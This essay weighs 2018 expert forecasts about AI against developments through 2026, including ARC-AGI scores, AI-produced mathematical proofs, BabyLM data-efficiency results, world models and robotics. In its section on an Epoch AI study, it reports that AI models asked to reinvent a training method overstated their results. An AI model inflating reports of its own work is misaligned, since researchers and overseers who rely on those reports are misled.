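The first systems to master SCAN were designed specifically for it. In 2020 Xinyun Chen and colleagues scored 100 per cent with a neural network that operated a symbolic machine, the kind of hybrid Marcus had in mind. Two years later Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google scored at least 99 per cent on every version with a general language model from OpenAI and 14 worked examples. Their prompts got the model to split a long command into shorter ones and translate these in order, using each answer in the next step. With an ordinary prompt for written-out reasoning, the same model scored only 16 per cent. SCAN had been online since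 2017, so the model might have seen it in training, but that can't explain why its score depended so heavily on the prompt.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves reported that a standard neural network could match people at tasks of this kind. They trained it on a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so memorising them was useless. The network needed unusual training but no symbolic parts, and changing the training is a much smaller concession than abandoning purely neural systems.

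### Puzzles that nobody has practised

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring a system's intelligence by its scores on particular tasks. He argued that a high score reveals little, because developers can raise it with more training or more built-in knowledge. A chess program, for example, can play brilliantly but do nothing else. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to test it. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

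A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid, getting every cell right. The real grids have up to 30 rows and columns. This invented example has one row of five cells:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | red, blank, blank, blank, blue | red, red, red, red, blue |
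| Second pair | blank, green, blank, blank, grey | blank, green, green, green, grey |
| Test | yellow, blank, blank, pink, blank | yellow, yellow, yellow, pink, blank |

The rule is to fill the gap with the colour on its left. Yellow and pink don't appear in the examples, so a solver that has only learned what to do with red and green will fail, much as Marcus's networks failed on odd numbers.

Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent. That December, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5 per cent, at great expense and after training on some of the public puzzles.

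The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original. In ARC-AGI-3, the system plays a small game and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores, standard setup or contest | Later scores, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 20% (contest, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | – |
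| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% (o3, May 2025); 24.03% (contest, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026); 91.25% (contest, 2026) | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026); 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026); 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The contest figures for ARC-AGI-2 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the November scores come from the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Contest programs must run offline, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the companies' models.

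The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI complained about the official setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its scores when OpenAI's software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it as it grew too long. With this change, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

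OpenAI's announcement of Astra highlighted the higher figure (EconoTimes, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting that figure to the software. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and if they did better with their memory restored, nobody would credit the memory alone. The standard setup is still the fairer way to compare models from different companies. But the adapted score is just as relevant to whether machines can do such puzzles at all, and even the standard score rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent in eight months.

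A better objection is that ARC puzzles are no longer as new to the models as Chollet intended. Companies know the format and can train on thousands of similar puzzles. The rules in the hidden tests are still new, so the scores are good evidence that models can form abstractions from a few examples, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a format they had never trained on.

### Why it helps to write out the steps

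Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a language model must give their final order after a hundred swaps of two cups each. The model computes each word with a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it must deal with all hundred swaps in one pass through those layers. If it writes down the new order after each swap, each pass has to deal with only one swap, because the previous order is already in the text.

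Theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that a computer could solve in a fixed number of parallel steps. If it writes out enough intermediate steps first, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time (strictly, in polynomial time).

In practice, writing out the working improved models' results greatly even before companies began to train models to do it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the PaLM model eight examples of school mathematics problems. PaLM solved 18 per cent of new problems when the examples contained only answers, and 57 per cent when they included the working. The reinforcement learning used to train o1 and R1 later taught models to produce much longer working and to check it.

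A model can also write a program, have an ordinary computer run it and read the result. In late 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues compared this with reasoning in words. When they replaced the numbers in a set of school problems with very large ones, the accuracy of the written-out reasoning fell from about 66 per cent to under 25, while that of the programs fell only from 72 to about 61. The model set up most problems correctly either way, but it made arithmetic errors that the computer avoided.

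Lean does a similar job for proofs. It is a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. A model can write a step, see whether Lean accepts it, and try again if not.

### The proofs of 2026

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck on a proof but almost certainly could not write the whole paper (quoted in Willison 2025). In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, it was the first AI proof that would have merited publication in a top journal if people had produced it. In August OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*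 quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not solved a Millennium Prize problem "(yet)".

The first of those came within weeks. One of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the equations can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* adds that groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between them. Hinton had told Ford that very advanced intelligence would take communities of AI systems, because a community can see more data than one system. His reason was slightly wrong, since these agents shared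 ideas more than data, but few others Ford spoke to imagined anything similar.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picks out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written, with "a completely new bizarre code" at its centre, but thought people had a lot to learn from it.

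Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyse the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. It counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of those it tried, and had solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs came with 42 per cent. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching, and the rest were mostly general proofs. On average, each result took about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, although some of the most famous took far more.

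On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is, in effect, that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the permanent, a quantity in algebra, is much harder to compute than a similar quantity, the determinant. The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*,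 calls it a warm-up for P versus NP, the central open problem in computer science.

Given these proofs, Hinton's claim about timing is not borne out for mathematics. He gave no number, and eight years could count as "quite a long time". But he also said that machines would overtake people at all sorts of other things first, and by late 2026 they were proving theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, while robots still struggled with housework.

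These mathematical results also bear on whether models can go beyond their training space. Nobody had proved the Unique Games Conjecture before, so no model can have memorised a proof. A proof may still be a new combination of known methods. Leech and colleagues report that the write-up of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That is compositional generalisation at a very high level, as is much good human mathematics. Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof makes it sound more original.

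### A problem that the models did not solve

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because the problem is exact and a machine can check the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a less exact problem. It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

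The result calls for caution, partly because it concerns only one task. OpenAI's models also failed on more than nine in ten of the mathematical problems they tried, and a person asked to reinvent one particular discovery would usually fail too. The overstated write-ups are more worrying than the low scores. In mathematics, Lean rejects a bad proof however confident the model is, but a researcher testing a training method has to notice that a result is weak, and these models did not do so reliably.

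Hinton spoke to Ford about "general reasoning capacity", and if his forecast is read that way, it is not yet settled. Machines are now better than people at some kinds of reasoning and still worse at others, and the difference seems to depend a good deal on whether there is a way to check the answer.

### Whether the new systems are hybrids

Marcus thinks events have proved him right about hybrids, which are usually called "neurosymbolic" systems. In a July 2025 piece, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that models had improved partly because they had started to run code, which is plainly symbol manipulation.

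There are good arguments for this. In his 2018 paper, Marcus asked for microprocessor-like operations, and a model with a code interpreter has access to an actual microprocessor. Gao and colleagues showed how much that can help. Lean is purely symbolic software, and the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes used it. Faisal credits the winners of the latest ARC contest with symbolic reasoning as well as with learning during the test. Marcus never wanted to abandon deep learning, so its success alone can't refute him. Hinton's joke about the carmakers has held up less well, since many AI systems now send their arithmetic to a conventional program.

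Marcus expected neural networks to handle perception and symbolic systems to handle abstraction and inference. In the systems of 2026, however, the network chooses what to prove, works out the approach and writes the code, while the symbolic program calculates and checks. The network is still doing the mathematics, just as a mathematician who uses a calculator is. It learned to write programs from examples of code and from further training, and nobody had to build symbolic operations into it.

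The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, allows a nearly direct comparison between hybrid systems and neural networks alone. In 2024 a DeepMind hybrid that worked largely in the proof checker Lean, after people had translated the problems, reached silver-medal standard. In 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold with language models that worked in ordinary language, without a proof checker. These results show that a neural network can reason at a high level without a symbolic system, though not that Lean is useless, since the later models were also better in other ways.

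Marcus could reply that written-out reasoning is itself made of symbols. A model turns its numbers into words, reads the words back and continues from there. This is a fair point, and it also counts against Hinton's picture, because a reasoning model produces thousands of symbols between question and answer, using long lists of numbers to compute each one. But the model learned to do this by predicting text and by trial and error, and nobody supplied the rules of inference.

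Marcus now makes a different argument about the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. If human-level AI had arrived, he says, it would not have needed the mathematician. He is probably right about that proof. His argument is harder to apply to the October results, because a company that gives a model 4,000 problems for a few hours each can't have provided much expert guidance on most of them.

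Marcus was right that the deep learning of 2018 was bad at abstraction and at handling new combinations, and SCAN is the clearest evidence. He was partly right that it would need symbolic tools. Most leading systems have them, and they make systems more accurate and their proofs easier to trust. The stronger claim, that neural networks could not learn to abstract and reason without symbolic machinery inside or beside them, has not held up.

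Of the views in this dispute, Hassabis's has held up best. He wanted to use the new methods to do what the old symbolic programs did, and language models that write code and proofs fit that description well. He was also right to list language understanding alongside concepts and transfer, though he didn't foresee how closely they would be connected. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from its prompt because it had been trained on text about almost every subject. Much of the progress on transfer therefore came from the same training as the progress on language.

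## Learning from few examples and from the physical world

In 2018 several researchers complained that machines needed far more experience than people to learn, and that the experience they got was the wrong kind. These researchers had three separate shortcomings in mind. GPT-3 could later learn a task from a few examples, but only after training on about 300 billion tokens of text.

Data efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Continual learning is adding knowledge after training without losing earlier knowledge. Grounding is connecting words to perception and action, not only to other words. A new kitchen assistant shows all three in her first week. She learns to run the dishwasher from one demonstration. On Friday she still remembers how, and she hasn't forgotten earlier skills such as riding a bicycle. When the cook shouts "hot", she knows what he means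 because she has burned her fingers before. A chatbot can take in the dishwasher's manual faster than she can, but it may no longer have that knowledge in the next conversation.

### How much practice a game takes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2016) made the fullest case that machines learned too slowly. They argued that a machine that learned as people do would need an infant's grasp of objects and of other people's goals. It would also need causal models, concepts built from reusable parts, and the ability to use earlier learning to pick up new tasks faster. They said their argument had little bearing on AI that wasn't meant to resemble human thinking.

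"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network trained on 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions eventually came close to his score, but after two hours of play one of them was barely better than random. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the tester within 20 minutes of practice. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as beating a friend by only a little, while the network would have needed retraining.

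In the interview published by Packt, Tenenbaum said that a child who sees one giraffe knows what a giraffe looks like. Gary Marcus called deep learning "incredibly greedy" for data. He thought this mattered little in Go but a lot in the real world, where data can be expensive. Yann LeCun said that people learn to drive in about 15 hours of practice without crashing into anything.

A reviewer objected to the Frostbite comparison on the grounds that people come to the game with years of related experience while the network starts from nothing, so the two are doing different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of putting their own point, that machines shouldn't start from scratch because people never do. They left open how much of people's head start was inborn. By their standard, a machine that first learned a great deal, by whatever means, and then picked up new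 tasks in minutes would count as a success.

Starting from scratch also turned out to be less of a handicap than it had seemed. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of DeepMind's MuZero, trained from scratch on 26 Atari games for two hours each, and its median score was above the human level. Like MuZero, it learned a model of each game and used it to plan. On Frostbite, however, it scored less than a tenth of the human result.

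Self-driving cars never came close to learning to drive in 15 hours. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By then its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. A learner who drives for 15 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 450 miles. Simulation did spare real cars the 10,000 drives off a cliff that LeCun had described, though he had told Ford that simulation didn't address his point about how people learn.

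Even this much practice didn't prepare the cars for everything. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks notes that human drivers tend to treat a dark light as a stop sign even if they don't know the rule.

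### A child's words and a model's words

Children in the United States hear fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on as many as 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age. Alibaba trained Qwen3, its 2025 model, on 36 trillion tokens.

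LeCun has argued in talks that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

roughly as much as the text behind the largest language models. On this count the child isn't economical at all. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, without much delay, so all that visual data can't be what lets children learn a language from so few words.

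The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest held since 2023, tests what a model can learn from at most 100 million words. Its best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, report a best score of 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. A person working alone scores about 90 per cent.

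The models do much worse on the constructions that interest linguists most. To turn "the boy who is crying is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first produces "is the boy who crying is hungry?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. Small models did little better than chance at forming questions, and training them on five times as much text did not help. Children handle syntax about as well as adults by the age of five, when they have heard some 50 million words.

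The models can also train on the same text more than once. The third BabyLM Challenge limited training to a billion words, counting repeats, because extra passes had raised scores the year before (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The record of 86 per cent predates that limit. In May 2026 the best English score on the new leaderboard was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Nearly all the evidence concerns English, although *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds Dutch and Chinese.

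Wilcox and colleagues, who organise the contest, stress that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, while Bazin and colleagues emphasise how far it still falls short. Both are right. Machines still learn less efficiently than children, even after three years of attempts by dozens of teams to close the gap.

### Learning from the prompt

Researchers call what GPT-3 did with its examples in-context learning. The model computes

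$$p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unchanged weights, the $x_i$ are sample questions, the $y_i$ are their answers and $x$ is the new question. Training on text encourages this, because many documents contain patterns, such as a glossary or a list of prices, and a network that notices the pattern early predicts the rest of the page better.

Children can learn a word from one example, and GPT-3 came close to that. OpenAI told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it wrote a plausible sentence using the invented verb in the past tense. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a harder task, translating Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The prompt contained a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. Gemini translated into Kalamang about as well as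 a person who had studied the same material, though it was worse at translating out of it. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models get almost all the benefit of such a grammar book from its translated sentences, not its explanations.

In-context learning is fast, but a model becomes capable of it only through slow training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the BabyLM models by prompting them, but found that 100 million words of training text were too few for robust in-context learning to emerge. They cite Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the circuits it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the number of words a child hears.

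A model that learns from a few examples in its prompt relies on the far larger amount of data used in pretraining. People also start with what they inherit, but evolution probably gave children a better way to learn, more than a stock of facts. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to store what a model learns from trillions of words.

Still, Lake and colleagues had asked for a machine that brings rich prior knowledge to a new task, and a pretrained language model does that. They also suggested that future networks might use earlier learning to draw more from very small amounts of data, and this has happened. The complaint that machines need too much data is still accurate, but that need slowed progress much less than Marcus expected, because text was cheap and a company has to pay for pretraining only once per model. He was right about fields without a large stock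 of cheap data, of which robotics is the main one.

### Keeping what was learned

A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends. In 2018, Rodney Brooks named day-to-day memory as one of the hurdles for AI. The obvious remedy is to train the model a little more each evening, but new training can erase what the model learned earlier, a long-known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

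Suppose a tiny network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero. The network first trains on one example, that the inputs (1, 1) should give 1, and backpropagation raises both weights to 0.5. Then it trains only on a second example, that (1, 0) should give 0, which pushes the first weight back to zero and leaves the second alone. The network now gets the second example right but outputs 0.5 for the first. Weights of 0 and 1 would have satisfied both, and the network would have found them if it had trained on the two examples together. Psychologists described this loss of earlier learning, now usually called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

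Large models also lose old knowledge when they are trained on new facts. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, working with Meta, trained a language model on new facts in the ordinary way, and its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89 per cent. With a popular method that trains small additions to the network and leaves the original weights alone, the score fell by 71 per cent. Their own method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that the model uses much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. With this method the model learned just as much, and its score fell by 11 per cent.

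At the start of 2026 most companies still worked around the problem by mixing old data with new, training a fresh version every few months, and letting models keep notes in the meantime. ChatGPT, for example, has saved notes about its users since 2024. One narrow exception is Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has updated its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

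Brooks forecast that a conversational agent able to carry long-term context would be in use by 2025. In January 2026 he judged this too optimistic, and wrote that language models would need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating. That verdict is a little harsh, since notes let a chatbot resume a project weeks later. But notes preserve facts better than skills, and a violinist who forgot each lesson overnight would make little progress even with a good diary. The claim that AI lacks this kind of memory is one of the few from 2018 that needed little revision by 2026, although AI has progressed a long way without it.

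### Words without things

Yoshua Bengio doubted that a computer could grasp the meaning of words without images or objects to connect them to. The early language models were trained only on text, so they can be used to test this.

Colour is a good test, since a text-only model has never seen any. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues measured the distances between the lists of numbers that several such models used to represent colour words, and compared them with how different the colours look to people. The two matched to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

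Models also learned something about space. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that a simple formula could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal numbers of Llama 2, which was trained only on text. To test whether a model could use such knowledge, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a small grid of typed characters and told it which position was "left". GPT-3 could then often work out which position was "right", and it did something similar with colours written as numerical codes, though smaller models mostly failed.

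Questions about the physical world were harder for GPT-3. PIQA, a 2019 test, consists of practical questions, such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. People got 95 per cent right and GPT-3 about 83 per cent. OpenAI suspected that 29 per cent of the questions overlapped with the training data, and GPT-3 scored three points lower without them.

The best evidence for Bengio's claim is a 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words on many qualities. The models agreed well with people about qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, less about how it looks or smells, and least about which parts of the body a person uses to interact with it. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual qualities.

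Text contains so much about the world because the people who wrote it could see and touch things. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue. Bengio's claim has partly held up for words about sensation and movement, but not for most of what people use language for, including conversation and practical advice. He was also surely right that pictures would be useful, and many leading models now train on them. But pictures have not yet helped models trained on only about as much language as a child encounters. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, no entry that used images beat the organisers' own models, and Charpentier and colleagues found such models still difficult to train a year later. They suspect that the contest's design is part of the reason.

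### Learning from video

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. A world model predicts how a scene will change, especially after an action. His approach, which he developed at Meta, avoids the blur that spoiled earlier attempts to predict video. It hides part of a clip and trains the network to reduce

$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E'(y) \rVert,$$

where $x$ is the visible part and $y$ the hidden part. $E$ and $E'$ turn video into lists of numbers, and $P$ predicts the second list from the first. Because the network never has to draw the hidden frames, its numbers can leave out what nobody could predict, such as the flutter of each leaf, and keep the position of a ball. The obvious way to cheat would be to turn every clip into the same list. To discourage this, $E'$ is a slowly changing copy of $E$ that training does not adjust directly.

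In early 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues gave such a network the kind of infant test that Gunning had suggested, checking whether its predictions were further off for impossible events than for possible ones. It picked out the impossible event 98 per cent of the time on one set of clips, but only 62 to 66 per cent of the time on two others. On a harder set released that June, most models scored at chance, while people were almost always right.

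In the same month Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Researchers connected it to arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings and gave it a photograph of the desired result. It predicted the outcomes of many short sequences of movements, chose the sequence whose outcome was closest to the photograph, made the first movement and repeated the process. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, but succeeded in only 25 per cent when the task was just to grasp a box. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds.

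This is real progress towards what LeCun described to Ford, since the network learned mostly by watching and needed very little robot data. But it is still far from a baby's grasp of the world, and even further from an orangutan's.

Brooks is scornful of much of this work. He calls it "wacky" to learn a world model from video games, because a game already contains a geometric model and a physics engine that anyone could license. That criticism doesn't apply to V-JEPA 2, which learned from video of the real world. His stronger objection is that robot training ignores forces and inertia, and so treats robots as "just apps with legs and arms". Video doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes, and V-JEPA 2 did worst at gripping.

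### Robots

Brooks told Ford that no robot was anywhere near as good as an insect. He estimated that some IKEA furniture he had recently put together took about 200 different dexterous tasks, and he thought that a few months' work might get one of his company's robots to do a coarse version of one of them. That April, two robot arms in Singapore had assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but the researchers had programmed the order of the steps.

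He also pointed out that a person can do remarkable things with a plastic grabber toy, so robots must need more than a better hand. Tenenbaum similarly said that robots could already open doors and pick things up, but that "their minds and brains hardly exist at all". He wanted to give them the mind of an 18-month-old first, then language, and then everything that people learn through language.

In January 2018, Brooks argued in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He promised to review his forecasts every year until 2050. In mid-2026, he declared two of the robot forecasts correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

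| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's account in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | 2026 at the earliest | No demonstration yet |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 at the earliest | Correct; no plausible demonstration yet |
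| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 at the earliest | Correct; no robot reliably does even one |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest, by 2040 he hoped | Open; suction grippers have improved, fingers very little |
| AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 at the earliest | Open |

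Brooks admits in his review that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. He is too generous to himself in counting them as something beyond deep learning, because the same review describes them as deep networks with many more layers. He had also told Ford that deep learning would not be the hot thing in ten years, and with little more than a year to go, that prediction looks wrong.

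His case is stronger on robots, though he overstates it in places. He writes that humanoid robots have not demonstrated any practical work. But by November 2025, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers in a Georgia warehouse, and Figure's robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory. These jobs are narrow and repetitive, but they are practical work.

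He also writes that learning methods have failed to speed up progress with robot hands. Results from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, suggest that learning is helping manipulation in general more than he allows. In 2025 its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, and later versions folded laundry and made espresso for hours. But the robots roll on wheels and hold things with two-fingered grippers, so they would fail his tests on both steps and fingers.

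Brooks's scepticism looks best founded when it comes to household robots. When 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned for a remote operator to do chores the robot couldn't. Brooks quotes several leaders of humanoid companies who told the *Wall Street Journal* that December that the machines were not yet ready. He expects the dexterity of robots in ordinary use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

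In 2024 researchers at Stanford University built a cheap two-armed robot with simple grippers, and a person steering it could cook and clean with it. This supports what Brooks said about the grabber toy. Much of what robots lacked was therefore control. Brooks now emphasizes touch and mechanics more, and he may be right about caring for a frail person, where the force of the machine's pull matters a great deal.

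Control is difficult to learn partly because there is no equivalent of the web for robot movements. V-JEPA 2 used 62 hours of robot data, and even a thousand times as much would be tiny compared with a language model's training data. The 2018 complaint about data efficiency therefore still applies almost fully to robots. Better learning from video might solve this problem, as LeCun hopes, and so might a large fleet of robots that record their own work.

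Tenenbaum's three stages came in a different order from the one he proposed. Machines learned language, and learned a great deal through it, before any of them could cope with an ordinary room as well as a toddler can. This counts only mildly against him, because he called his order the most interesting and valuable one and said that which kind of AI came first would depend on what people chose to pursue. His claim that a robot with the mind of an 18-month-old would be very useful is untested, because nobody has built one.

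Of the claims about experience and the physical world, Brooks's claim that robots lack human dexterity has held up best. It was specific, and he has revisited it every year. The robots that provide the best evidence against it still cannot carry a parcel up a flight of stairs.

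## Scale, which few of them named

Brooks, Pearl and the others answered Ford by naming an ability or a method. None of the nine said that AI mainly needed scaling, which means using larger networks, more data and more computation while keeping much the same method. Scaling did more for AI in the next five years than anything on their lists except learning without labels.

The omission is odd because they knew that scale had revived their field. In the book's introduction, Ford said neural networks had returned because of decades of growth in computing power and a huge increase in data. Two of the nine came close to naming scale. Hassabis thought reinforcement learning would be sufficient once people scaled it up enough, and by 2019 LeCun was talking about very large networks, but each saw size as a way to get more out of a method he already favoured. Of Ford's other interviewees, the inventor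 Ray Kurzweil probably came closest. He based his forecasts largely on the exponential growth of computing power, though he also expected researchers to need ideas from the brain.

Ford's question may partly explain why few researchers named scale. He asked what hurdles remained, which encourages people to name something missing, and using the same methods at a thousand times the scale doesn't sound like an answer to that.

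### People who bet on size

While Ford was still interviewing, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute" (May 2018). They estimated how many arithmetic operations had gone into training the best-known AI systems since 2012. For the largest systems, that number had doubled about every three and a half months, growing 300,000-fold in total. If it had doubled every two years, roughly the pace at which computer chips had improved, it would have grown about sevenfold. They expected the trend to continue for a while and thought people should prepare for systems far more capable than existing ones.

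The pace did not last. At that rate, GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which came out two and a half years earlier. It used at most a few times as much. Epoch AI later found that the computation used to train leading models still grew four- or fivefold a year.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2018, was one of the two students behind Hinton's 2012 image-recognition victory. In a 2014 talk he said that if you train a very big network on a big dataset, "success is guaranteed". In November 2018 he reviewed six years of results and concluded that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. But even at OpenAI, it wasn't obvious that text would benefit most from scaling. The lab's showpiece that year was a program that played the video game Dota 2 and practised against itself for the equivalent of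 180 years a day.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case for scale in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (March 2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but each time a simpler program that could use more computation overtook theirs. He thought search and learning were the methods that kept benefiting from more computation.

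Rodney Brooks replied within a week in "A Better Lesson". He wrote that people were still building in knowledge by designing the networks and choosing the data. Image-recognition networks, for example, worked well partly because someone had designed them to treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as it had.

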